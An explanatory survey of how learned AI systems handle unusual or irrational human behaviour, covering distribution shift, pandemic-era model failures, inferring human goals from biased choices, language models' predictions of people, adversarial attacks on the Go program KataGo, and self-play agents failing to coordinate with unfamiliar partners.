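# How well learned AI systems handle unusual and unpredictable people

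## What counts as an unusual human input, and why do learned systems struggle with it?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, route planners, game-playing programs and large language models (LLMs). LLMs learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it, and developers then tune them to follow instructions and converse. A system's training distribution is the range of situations in its data and how often each occurs. For a system that deals with the public, this is mostly a record of what people usually said, bought or did.

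People mistype, leave out important details, buy things they will never use, play games by house rules, and talk to a satnav about things other than directions. Each of these events is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common. Engineers call this the long tail. A system is robust if its performance falls only a little when inputs differ from those it was trained on.

Whether an input is unusual depends as much on the system's training data as on the person. A customer who ordered fifty face masks stood out in 2019 sales data but not in April 2020. A system trained on one hospital's records may struggle with a patient whose symptoms are common in another hospital's records.

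### Five kinds of unusual input

Noisy input is ordinary behaviour that gets distorted before it reaches the system, such as when a thumb hits the wrong key or a passing lorry drowns out half a spoken sentence. Incomplete input leaves out something the right answer depends on, as when a traveller on a borrowed phone asks for the next train home without saying where home is. Irrational input works against the person's own aims. For example, someone might pay credit card interest every month despite having enough savings to clear the debt. Researchers have built formal models of such choices.

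Unconventional input follows a rule that few other people follow, such as a house rule in a board game. A group at the University of Southern California used house rules to test learned programs. One member explained in The Conversation that they changed a digital version of Monopoly so that a player who passes Go pays a wealth tax instead of collecting $200. A human player would probably start to keep some cash in hand before reaching Go. A program that had learned to buy property aggressively might run short of money, and would probably need many games to adjust. The group's software compares how often a program wins before and after the rule change.

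Mischievous input comes from someone who knows what the system is for and misuses it for fun. For example, a teenager might tell the kitchen speaker to put ninety tins of sardines on the family's shopping list.

The five kinds call for different handling. A system needs to correct a noisy message, ask about an incomplete one, and learn an odd convention, but it can ignore a joke or play along with it. The input often doesn't show which kind it is. An order for ninety tins of sardines may be a prank, a slip for nine, or an accurate request from someone stocking a boat, and the speaker receives the same words in each case.

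Unusual human inputs differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to cause an error. An attacker typically runs a program that repeatedly alters an image or text and checks the system's output until it is wrong. This search can find failures that no ordinary user would encounter, so a system may be easy to attack and still cope well with the public. It may also resist known attacks but respond badly to a confused customer. The distinction is less clear when a person keeps rephrasing a request until a chatbot grants a discount, because that person is doing the attacker's search by hand.

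### Fitting a system to the average

Developers usually start with many recorded pairs of an input x, such as a customer's message, and the correct output y, such as the department that dealt with it. The program contains adjustable numbers, from a handful to many billions, which it uses to compute an output for a recorded x. A formula called the loss measures how far this output is from the recorded y. The training procedure then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next records. After enough rounds, the average loss over all the records is low.

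The procedure does not take into account how that loss is distributed among people. Suppose the users form groups, where group G makes up a share π(G) of all cases and the system's error in that group is R(G). The average error is then the sum of π(G) × R(G) over all groups, so a group with a share of one in a thousand contributes only one thousandth of its error to the total. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof that any alternative to the available model with the lowest average error does worse for at least one group, unless the two models have the same error in every group. If the alternative did better for some groups and no worse for any, its average error would be lower, which contradicts the starting assumption. So a developer who replaces the lowest-average model with one that serves rare users better must accept a higher error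 for some other group.

Rare cases also have less influence during training. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected size of the adjustment a fact produces in a language model is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the training text. Common facts keep adjusting the model in the same direction, while rare facts adjust it only occasionally, and later adjustments can undo their effect. A model can also lower its loss by predicting whatever is typical. If asked about a particular person born in eighteenth-century France, for example, it may do best on average by predicting a peasant. The same tendency affects a customer with an odd request, because the likeliest reading of the request is the one that would fit most other customers.

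An experiment with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, isolates this pull. The model had to decode messages in a simple cipher, a mechanical task in which the plausibility of the answer should make no difference. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. Newer models may well score higher on both, but the experiment shows that a system can lose most of its accuracy solely because the message is rare, even when the procedure is no harder.

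The trade-off in the proof holds for a fixed set of candidate models, and developers can enlarge that set. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and text models of various sizes to minimize average error, then measured how each model performed on the group it served worst. Larger models never did worse for that group and often did better. The gains were most consistent for models trained on a broad collection of data before being fitted to the task. This is evidence against the idea that rare users must lose out as systems grow, but it covers only groups that were present in the training data, and the large models of 2021 were tiny by present standards.

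An average error rate can hide how badly a system handles unusual inputs. If a system errs on 1% of usual inputs and 30% of unusual ones, and 2% of inputs are unusual, its average error is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%, which looks excellent. If the unusual share rises to 20%, the average becomes 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%, more than four times as high, even though the system hasn't changed.

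| | 2% unusual | 20% unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.58% | 6.8% |
| Average error after halving the error on usual inputs | 1.09% | 6.4% |
| Average error after halving the error on unusual inputs | 1.28% | 3.8% |

The lower rows show why even careful developers end up with such systems. When unusual inputs make up 2% of the traffic, work on the usual inputs raises the average more than work on the unusual ones, but at 20% the same work is nearly useless.

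Testing doesn't reliably catch the problem either, because the test cases normally come from the same record as the training data. A random test of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 unusual ones. If the system fails on 6 of those 20, its true error rate on unusual inputs could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Testers report the average over all 1,000 cases, which is much more precise.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

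A test set can only contain what somebody has already recorded, but it is possible to estimate how much is missing. This quantity, called the missing mass, is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to the work of the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

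Suppose a company logs 10,000 requests and sorts them into kinds, and 300 of these kinds occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next request is of a kind not in the log is 300 / 10,000, or about 3%. If we removed one request from the log at random, its kind would be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 300 requests that are the only one of their kind. The next request should behave much like one drawn at random from the log, so we use the same probability for it.

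The estimate is accurate for such a simple method. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for a sample of n. With 10,000 requests, that gives a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the company can trust that the answer is near 3%. The estimate doesn't show what the unseen requests will be, and it depends on how finely the company sorted the log. The figure would fall if the company counted every refund request as one kind, and rise if it counted a refund for a wedding cake that arrived in the wrong city as a separate kind.

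A system won't necessarily fail on a kind of request it hasn't seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to birthdays, which are a harder case. If 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear there exactly once, a language model trained only on that text should misstate at least about 20% of birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out a missing one from anything else it has learned. Human requests do follow patterns, and someone who can handle cakes and wrong addresses will manage the wedding cake. The harm from rare requests therefore depends on how much they share with common ones.

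When unusual examples have little in common, a system has to retain them individually. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues on theoretical grounds that limiting memorisation raises the error on long-tailed data, and that the increase can be larger for small groups and for groups made up of many distinct subgroups. Such limits include compressing a model to save memory and training it so that nobody can extract personal records from it. Protecting privacy in this way can therefore increase errors most for the people who are least like everyone else.

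### How the distribution moves

The Good-Turing estimate relies on tomorrow's requests coming from the same distribution as yesterday's. A change in that distribution is called a distribution shift, and statisticians sort shifts by which probability has changed. An airline, for example, might use a system that reads each message (x) and predicts what the writer wants (y).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x), the probability of each wish given the message, stays the same. For example, the airline opens a holiday route, and families start sending long messages full of children's ages, where business travellers wrote two lines. Any given message still asks for the same thing as before, but more of the messages are now of kinds the system rarely saw in training. The rise from 2% to 20% in the example above is a covariate shift.

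In label shift, P(y) changes, but people with a given wish still write the same kinds of messages. For example, if baggage handlers strike, complaints about lost bags might rise from one message in thirty to one in three, with the same wording as before. A vague message such as "still nothing!!" is then much more likely to be about a bag, and a system that relies on the old proportions will tend to misread it.

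Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same words come to express a different wish. "Is my flight still going ahead?" would normally be a question about departure times, but in a month of mass cancellations, many people who write it are hoping for a refund. This is the worst of the three for a learned system, because more training on old records makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

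People may also change their behaviour because the system is there. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, describes how the navigation service predicts a jam half an hour ahead and sends the driver another way. If enough drivers follow the advice, the jam may never form, which makes a sound prediction false, or it may form on the side road instead. Retraining on fresh data helps only for a while, because the new version changes what people do again. Forecasts of Covid infections had a related problem. According to CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, government measures kept changing how many people fell ill and who got tested, so both the outcome and the models' input data kept changing. Most of the forecasts that worked covered only the next five days.

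### Spring 2020

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic is the best historical example of many people behaving unusually at once. Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* lists the top ten Amazon.com searches for the week of 12 to 18 April 2020. All ten were for masks, toilet paper, paper towels, hand sanitiser or disinfectant. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had dropped out of the top ten within days.

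The clearest record of how the pandemic affected a working model comes from Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries for customers. Its model predicted whether an item would be on the shelf in a given store, using shoppers' past reports of whether they had found it. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's measure of accuracy fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March, as customers stockpiled, and had recovered to only about 85% by June. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* mentions a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. If the two figures describe the same fall, part of it was due to empty shelves, and the 32-point drop overstates how badly the model did.

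Instacart's main remedy was to have its model use a shorter period of past data. The company says the model looked back over a week or even three days instead of 30 days, while Vanian reports up to ten days instead of several weeks. Google did something similar after traffic worldwide fell by as much as half. According to Lau, its models began to prioritise patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones. Instacart's director of machine learning told Vanian the choice was a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. A shorter window makes the long tail harder to handle, because a few days of data contain fewer rare events than a month does, and more of what comes next will be new to the model. Instacart also began to drop items from search results when the model predicted that they were out of stock. This spared customers some disappointment, but an item that customers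 can't find gets fewer orders, and so fewer reports that it is back in stock.

In other cases, people made up for the algorithms' failures. At the clothing company Stitch Fix, algorithms recommend garments to human stylists, who make the final choice. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter, and that the stylists had to anticipate tastes the algorithms had missed. Pandemic vocabulary was new to Facebook's translation system, and engineers had to adapt it quickly.

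There is less evidence from beyond individual companies. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, surveyed banks in August 2020, and around 35% reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The likely reasons were unemployment and the suspension of mortgage payments, which also disrupted the banks' traditional statistical models. The survey did not measure how large the harm was, but the results do not indicate a general collapse, since none of the banks thought machine learning had become less important to them.

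In hospitals, it can be hard to tell whether a system has failed at all. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before the first Covid case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. Some rise in the proportion of patients with alerts was likely, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were correct. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

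Instacart could track its model's decline almost daily because every order came back marked found or not found, and nurses notice when too many alarms go off. An alarm that fails to sound gives no such sign, so the most worrying result from the period may be one that two hospital researchers describe in New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives*. They studied an algorithm that identifies the sickest cancer patients so that doctors can discuss end-of-life care with them while there is time. During the pandemic, it was 30% less likely to identify such a patient correctly.

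## How do systems predict people who do not act rationally?

Instacart and Google responded to the events of 2020 by refitting their models to newer records, without needing to explain why people had changed their habits. Other systems need some explanation of why people act as they do. A driving program has to predict whether the car behind will make room, and a recommender should ideally infer from a user's clicks what that user will be glad to have watched. These systems rely on a human model, which is an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. A programmer may specify the model, or a system may learn it from data. The simplest human model is a perfect optimiser, who always chooses the best option. A noisy optimiser does the same but makes random mistakes. An imitator has no goals and repeats the kind of behaviour found in its records.

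### Choosing the best option, most of the time

A perfect optimiser calculates the expected value of each option and chooses the one with the highest. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this model to infer what people want from what they do. A program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which that behaviour would have been the best available. Because the model doesn't allow for mistakes, a single one is enough to produce a wrong inference. If a driver misses her motorway exit by accident, the program infers that she wanted to go on to the next town.

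Researchers therefore usually assume a noisy optimiser. The standard version is called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from statistical physics:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

V(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all the options b, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better ones. With two options worth 1 and 0 and β = 2, the top of the fraction is exp(2) = 7.39 and the bottom is 7.39 + 1, so the person chooses the better option 88% of the time. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at β = 5 the person chooses the better one 99% of the time. Mistakes are also more common when the options are closer in value. If the worse option were worth 0.9, a person with β = 2 would pick the better one only 55% of the time, as someone might when choosing in a hurry between two similar brands of tea.

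The Boltzmann model poorly describes mistakes that lean one way. Suppose a student values finishing her essay at 1 and watching television at 0, but watches television ten evenings in a row. With β = 2, each of those evenings has a probability of 12% if she prefers the essay and 88% if she prefers television, a ratio of 7.39. Over ten evenings, the ratio grows to about 485 million to one in favour of her preferring television. A programmer can lower β to allow for more mistakes, but even at β = 0 the model predicts that she will work on half the evenings. More data makes the inference worse, because the model treats each evening as an independent mistake, while procrastination is the same mistake each time.

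Loss aversion also causes trouble for a program that models people as noisy optimisers. A bet that wins £110 on heads and loses £100 on tails gains £5 on average, so noisy optimisers who want money accept it at least half the time, however random their choices are. Someone who feels losses more keenly than gains may refuse it every time. The program can fit her refusals only by giving the bet a negative value, for example by inferring that she dislikes money.

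### How a temptation becomes a goal

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates people who discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward by one plus a multiple of the delay. If the delay is in days and the multiple is 1, such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because 100 is more than 110/2. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

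One of these simulated people, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the cafe is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6, and that she divides each value by one plus the minutes until she gets it. At the start, the shop is five minutes away and the cafe seven, so the doughnut counts for 6/6 = 1 and the cafe for 10/8 = 1.25, and she heads for the cafe. One minute from the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/2 = 3 and the cafe for 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in.

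A program that models people as noisy optimisers assumes that the value Alice places on each destination doesn't change along the way. If she prefers the cafe, the program has to treat her stop at the doughnut shop as a mistake. One such stop is weak evidence that she prefers doughnuts, particularly as she had already passed a nearer branch of the same shop. But when she gives in again on another day, the program can avoid assuming two mistakes by inferring that she values doughnuts above the cafe. On a third day she takes a long detour that keeps her away from the shop and eats at the cafe, and the program treats this as noise. It has inferred that the temptation was her goal, and an assistant built on it would direct her to the doughnuts.

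Evans and colleagues included hyperbolic discounting as a possible explanation in their program. From three such outings, two to the doughnut shop and one to the cafe, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to Alice preferring the cafe. Of 50 people shown the same outings, 54% agreed, with a margin of 7 points either way. That margin includes an even split, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people would choose the cafe, but it does suggest that people don't just count visits. In a separate test, 120 people who were told beforehand that the walker usually liked the cafe rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

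The paper also mentions a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Evans and colleagues told their program which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program can't work out both people's biases and their goals from behaviour alone, however long it watches them.

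They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R scores what can happen, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, any reward function at all fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Take the saver from the previous section who keeps paying credit card interest:

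| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep more of their money | Sensibly, except that they overlook their savings |
| To do exactly what they do, interest included | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything they do | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that no goal could alter |
| To lose money | By the sensible planner in the first row, run in reverse |

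All five rows predict the same payments. Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that writes out each one. Every explanation must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The second row needs only that program plus a line that awards a point for doing whatever it outputs. The third and fourth rows are nearly as short. The first row is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each of the person's biases is. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

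Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, which they argue for but don't prove. The reversed-goal problem doesn't depend on it. Turning the first row into the fifth takes two minus signs, so the two are almost the same length, and favoring simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short.

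A system can predict the next payment without resolving this ambiguity, but the ambiguity matters for a system that is supposed to help, which might clear the debt or, if the last row is right, find a card with a higher rate. People face the same ambiguity with one another and usually agree on who is being foolish, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Those assumptions still vary, since people disagree about which choices are rational and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Loss aversion, for example, can be interpreted as an error or as a real dislike of losing.

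### What a known bias reveals

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions would be enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) supports this hope in a restricted setting, where people repeatedly make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, such as whether to operate on a patient. Their values show in how they trade one type of mistake against another. The paper gives conditions under which an observer can identify that trade-off exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Greater uncertainty makes this easier. Almost any doctor would operate on a clear case, so the borderline cases show how much worse she thinks it is to miss a disease than to operate unnecessarily.

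In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a program can sometimes learn more about a simulated person's goals when that person acts irrationally. They started from the standard equation for planning, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and changed one part at a time. Counting fewer future steps makes a simulated person short-sighted, magnifying losses makes them loss-averse, and inflating the chances of good outcomes makes them optimistic. A program that was given each person's bias then estimated their goals from their actions. In small random worlds, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the program learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

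People who plan badly can reveal more about what they want than people who plan well, because their mistakes depend on their priorities. In a simulated driving task, a driver had to merge between two cars, and a program had to work out which of four sets of priorities the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their priorities, so the program learned almost nothing from them (an information gain of 0.004, where 1.39 would identify the right set). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. This raised the information gain to 0.696, about enough to rule out two of the four sets.

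The benefit disappears if the program has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as noisy optimisers, the program could do worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did better than with the noisy model when it was given the type of bias but not its exact strength, or a slightly different form of short-sightedness from the person's own.

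The people in these experiments were all simulated, each with one bias chosen by the researchers. Real people have several biases at once, and nobody has a reliable record of their true goals to check the answers against. Chan and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt by Rohin Shah and others to learn the biases from data, which brought very little benefit. Shah's team blamed a brittle learning method. The two sets of results are compatible, since a program can learn a great deal from a bias that is specified in advance, but someone has to specify it using information other than the person's behaviour.

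### What language models expected of people

LLMs learn a model of human behavior from text, without anyone specifying it. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined that model in several LLMs from 2024. The LLMs had to predict what people would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one.

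Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict which gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. Written reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with the rule from 0.41 to 0.93, but raised its correlation with people's real choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo seemed at times to ignore the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, and its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

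The researchers suspect that edited text is partly to blame, because editing removes many of the writers' mistakes before publication. In a second experiment, LLMs judged how much someone liked a sweet from the alternatives that person had turned down. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, who also reasoned as if the chooser were rational. Because LLMs can share this assumption with their users, they can seem to be good judges of people even when they predict behavior badly.

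These results describe models that developers have since replaced, and the results for newer models are mixed. Larger and more advanced models tend to choose more like people on questions of preference, but often give the rational answer on questions of belief. These findings are about the models' own choices, however, and a model could choose rationally and still predict that people won't.

### Centaur, an imitator trained on experiments

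The alternative is to train an LLM directly on records of what people did. This approach does not assume that people choose well, so the model can learn to imitate procrastination as easily as sensible behavior. It still assumes that new people will behave like those in the training data. Developers use models that imitate people as practice partners for game-playing agents, and they use LLMs to simulate users in tests.

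The most ambitious example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, and trained it on Psych-101, their collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Training kept the original model's parameters fixed and adjusted a small added set, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Only errors in predicting the participants' responses counted towards the loss.

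Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tried experiments that were missing from Psych-101, and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models from psychology. They report the scores as average log-likelihoods, which convert into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what a participant actually chose:

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised models |
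|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task, three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its largest lead is in the third row, where the specialised model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Psych-101 did contain tasks with more than three options, so the change was less new to Centaur than it may appear. Logical reasoning was an entirely new subject, and Centaur's gain over Llama there was small.

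Several researchers doubt that these scores show what the paper's title suggests. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint, suggests that Centaur may predict choices without using the task in the way a participant does. It could do this by copying earlier choices, because the main test supplies them for each participant, and someone who has pressed the left button six times may well press it again. Binz and colleagues ran a harder test on three tasks, in which Centaur had to continue from its own answers. On a task about exploring two options, it scored about as well as people (54.1 points for Centaur and 52.8 for people). On another, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among participants rather than a single average strategy. Copying earlier answers is unlikely to produce that mixture, but the harder test covered only three of the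 160 tasks.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues ran their own tests of Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice tracked how long people took to make it, which is a weaker claim than that Centaur responds at human speed.

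*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the approach itself. It argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since Centaur includes no mechanism for how people decide and could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. This matters less to an engineer who only needs to predict the next choice. But without a mechanism, the model also doesn't represent what people want separately from what they do, so correctly predicting that a smoker will light up gives an assistant no reason to help them quit.

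Psych-101 also leans heavily towards participants from Western, educated populations in rich democracies. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants from the same experiments it was trained on, so the average scores are weak evidence of how it handles unusual people. In a set of economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's moves, but only 35% of the moves of an artificial agent with matching statistics. Human participants had also predicted people better than the agent, and Binz and colleagues count this similarity in Centaur's favour. But a person who plays by an odd rule may be as hard for Centaur to predict as the agent was.

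## Why can a system beat strong opponents and still fail with an unfamiliar partner?

In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A system doesn't need to predict people in these games, because one way of playing is safe against any opponent. When two players have to work together, success depends much more on what the partner does.

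### Playing safely against anyone

An agent, meaning a system that takes actions towards a goal, can play rock-paper-scissors by choosing each shape at random with equal probability. Whatever the opponent shows, the agent is equally likely to win, lose or draw. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, its expected score per round is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 0 = 0. This is true whether the opponent shows rock every time or chooses by the colour of passing cars. Even an opponent who knows the agent's method can't do better, provided they can't predict the random choices.

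The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a safe way to play. If x is the agent's strategy, y the opponent's and U(x, y) the agent's expected score, then

max over x of [min over y of U(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of U(x, y)] = v

The left side is the best score the agent can guarantee itself against the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest score an opponent can hold the agent to when the agent replies as well as possible. The two sides are equal, and their value v is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy that achieves the left side is called a minimax strategy, and an agent that follows one will average at least v against any opponent, however odd.

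An odd opponent can raise this score but can't lower it. In rock-paper-scissors, every shape does equally well against an agent that plays at random, so an odd choice of shapes makes no difference. But if the opponent hesitates too long and forfeits a round, the agent gains a point. There are many more ways to blunder in chess, and players who make eccentric moves often weaken their own position.

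However, a minimax agent may pass up easy wins. Against someone who shows rock 60% of the time and the other shapes 20% each, an agent that always shows paper would average 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, while the minimax agent, which picks each shape equally often at random, still averages 0. To earn those points, an agent needs a model of the human, such as the noisy optimiser of the Boltzmann formula, and it can lose points if the model is wrong. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent that always shows paper loses every round. The minimax guarantee also doesn't extend to negotiation or to the board game Diplomacy, where players can gain by helping one another.

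Large games have too many strategies for anyone to calculate a minimax strategy directly, so developers often use self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why this suits zero-sum games. Training keeps rewarding the agent for exploiting its opponent, so each weakness it finds in its copy leads to new situations to learn from. In rock-paper-scissors, if a copy favours rock, paper becomes the better choice, which in turn makes scissors the better choice, so no fixed habit lasts.

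### The gap that self-play left in Go

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. The usual scoring rules don't allow draws, so one colour always wins if both sides play perfectly, though nobody knows which. A perfect (minimax) player that took each colour equally often would therefore win at least half its games against any opponent.

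KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional, does not meet that standard. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. In the most successful attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo tends to respond too late to save it. The attack could win even when KataGo ran up to ten million steps of search before each move. The team's Go expert learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

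The likely reason is that self-play gave KataGo little practice with such rings. A minimax strategy has to hold up against every possible opponent, but self-play tests an agent only against the opponents that training produces. If two strong copies rarely build a large ring and then fight over it, misjudging one hardly affects the result of training. Extra search helps only to a limited extent, because the program uses the same learned judgement to evaluate the positions it reaches.

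KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by taking an earlier attacking program and training it further against the repaired versions:

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

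Between these two tests, KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training data, and the next attack succeeded with a larger, oblong ring. The attackers won less often than they had against the original program, so the repairs made KataGo harder to beat. But they still won 56% of games, which is more than a minimax player would ever lose if the colours were evenly split. The researchers also note that a human can easily handle these positions correctly. Newer versions of KataGo may have improved further.

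Finding KataGo's weakness took a program built for that purpose, and someone who just plays oddly would almost certainly still lose to KataGo. In a zero-sum game, unusual play helps only if it exploits a specific weakness in the opponent. But a cooperative system can fail with a partner who isn't trying to exploit anything.

### Two doors

Suppose two players each choose the left or right door without talking, and both score a point if they choose the same one. An agent trained on this game by self-play chooses roughly at random at first. But once its copy goes left slightly more often, going left becomes slightly more likely to score, and training makes both copies choose left more often. They end up going left every time and scoring in every round.

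When an agent that always goes left meets a person who goes right 70% of the time, they succeed in only 30% of rounds. The person isn't playing badly, and would succeed in 70% of rounds with an agent that had happened to learn to go right. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the agent's habit is stable. Jha and colleagues point out that once two cooperating copies find something that works, neither gains by changing its behavior alone, so self-play stops producing new experience.

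The agent could toss a coin, which would succeed in half the rounds on average, whatever the partner does. No strategy can guarantee more, and with ten doors the best guarantee is a tenth. In a zero-sum game, an agent can expect no more than its guaranteed score against a perfect opponent, but two players in the door game can score perfectly if they share a convention, a regular way of choosing between equally good options. To reach that score, the agent has to find out which convention its partner follows.

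The number of possible conventions grows quickly as more players join. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in the middle of a small grid with four goals around it. The team earned the full score when each agent stood on a different goal, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the goals. Agents trained by self-play scored an average of 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other training runs, which differed only in their random starting point.

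### A kitchen for two

Researchers mostly study this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a tiny grid kitchen, where they carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward, typically 20 points per soup. At each step, a cook can move one square, stay put, or pick up or put down an item. In the Coordination Ring layout, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

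The aim is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner the agent has never trained or practiced with. Kang and colleagues measured how far plain self-play falls short of this. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents scored 287 points (about 14 soups) with copies of themselves, but 41 points (about two soups) with agents from other training runs.

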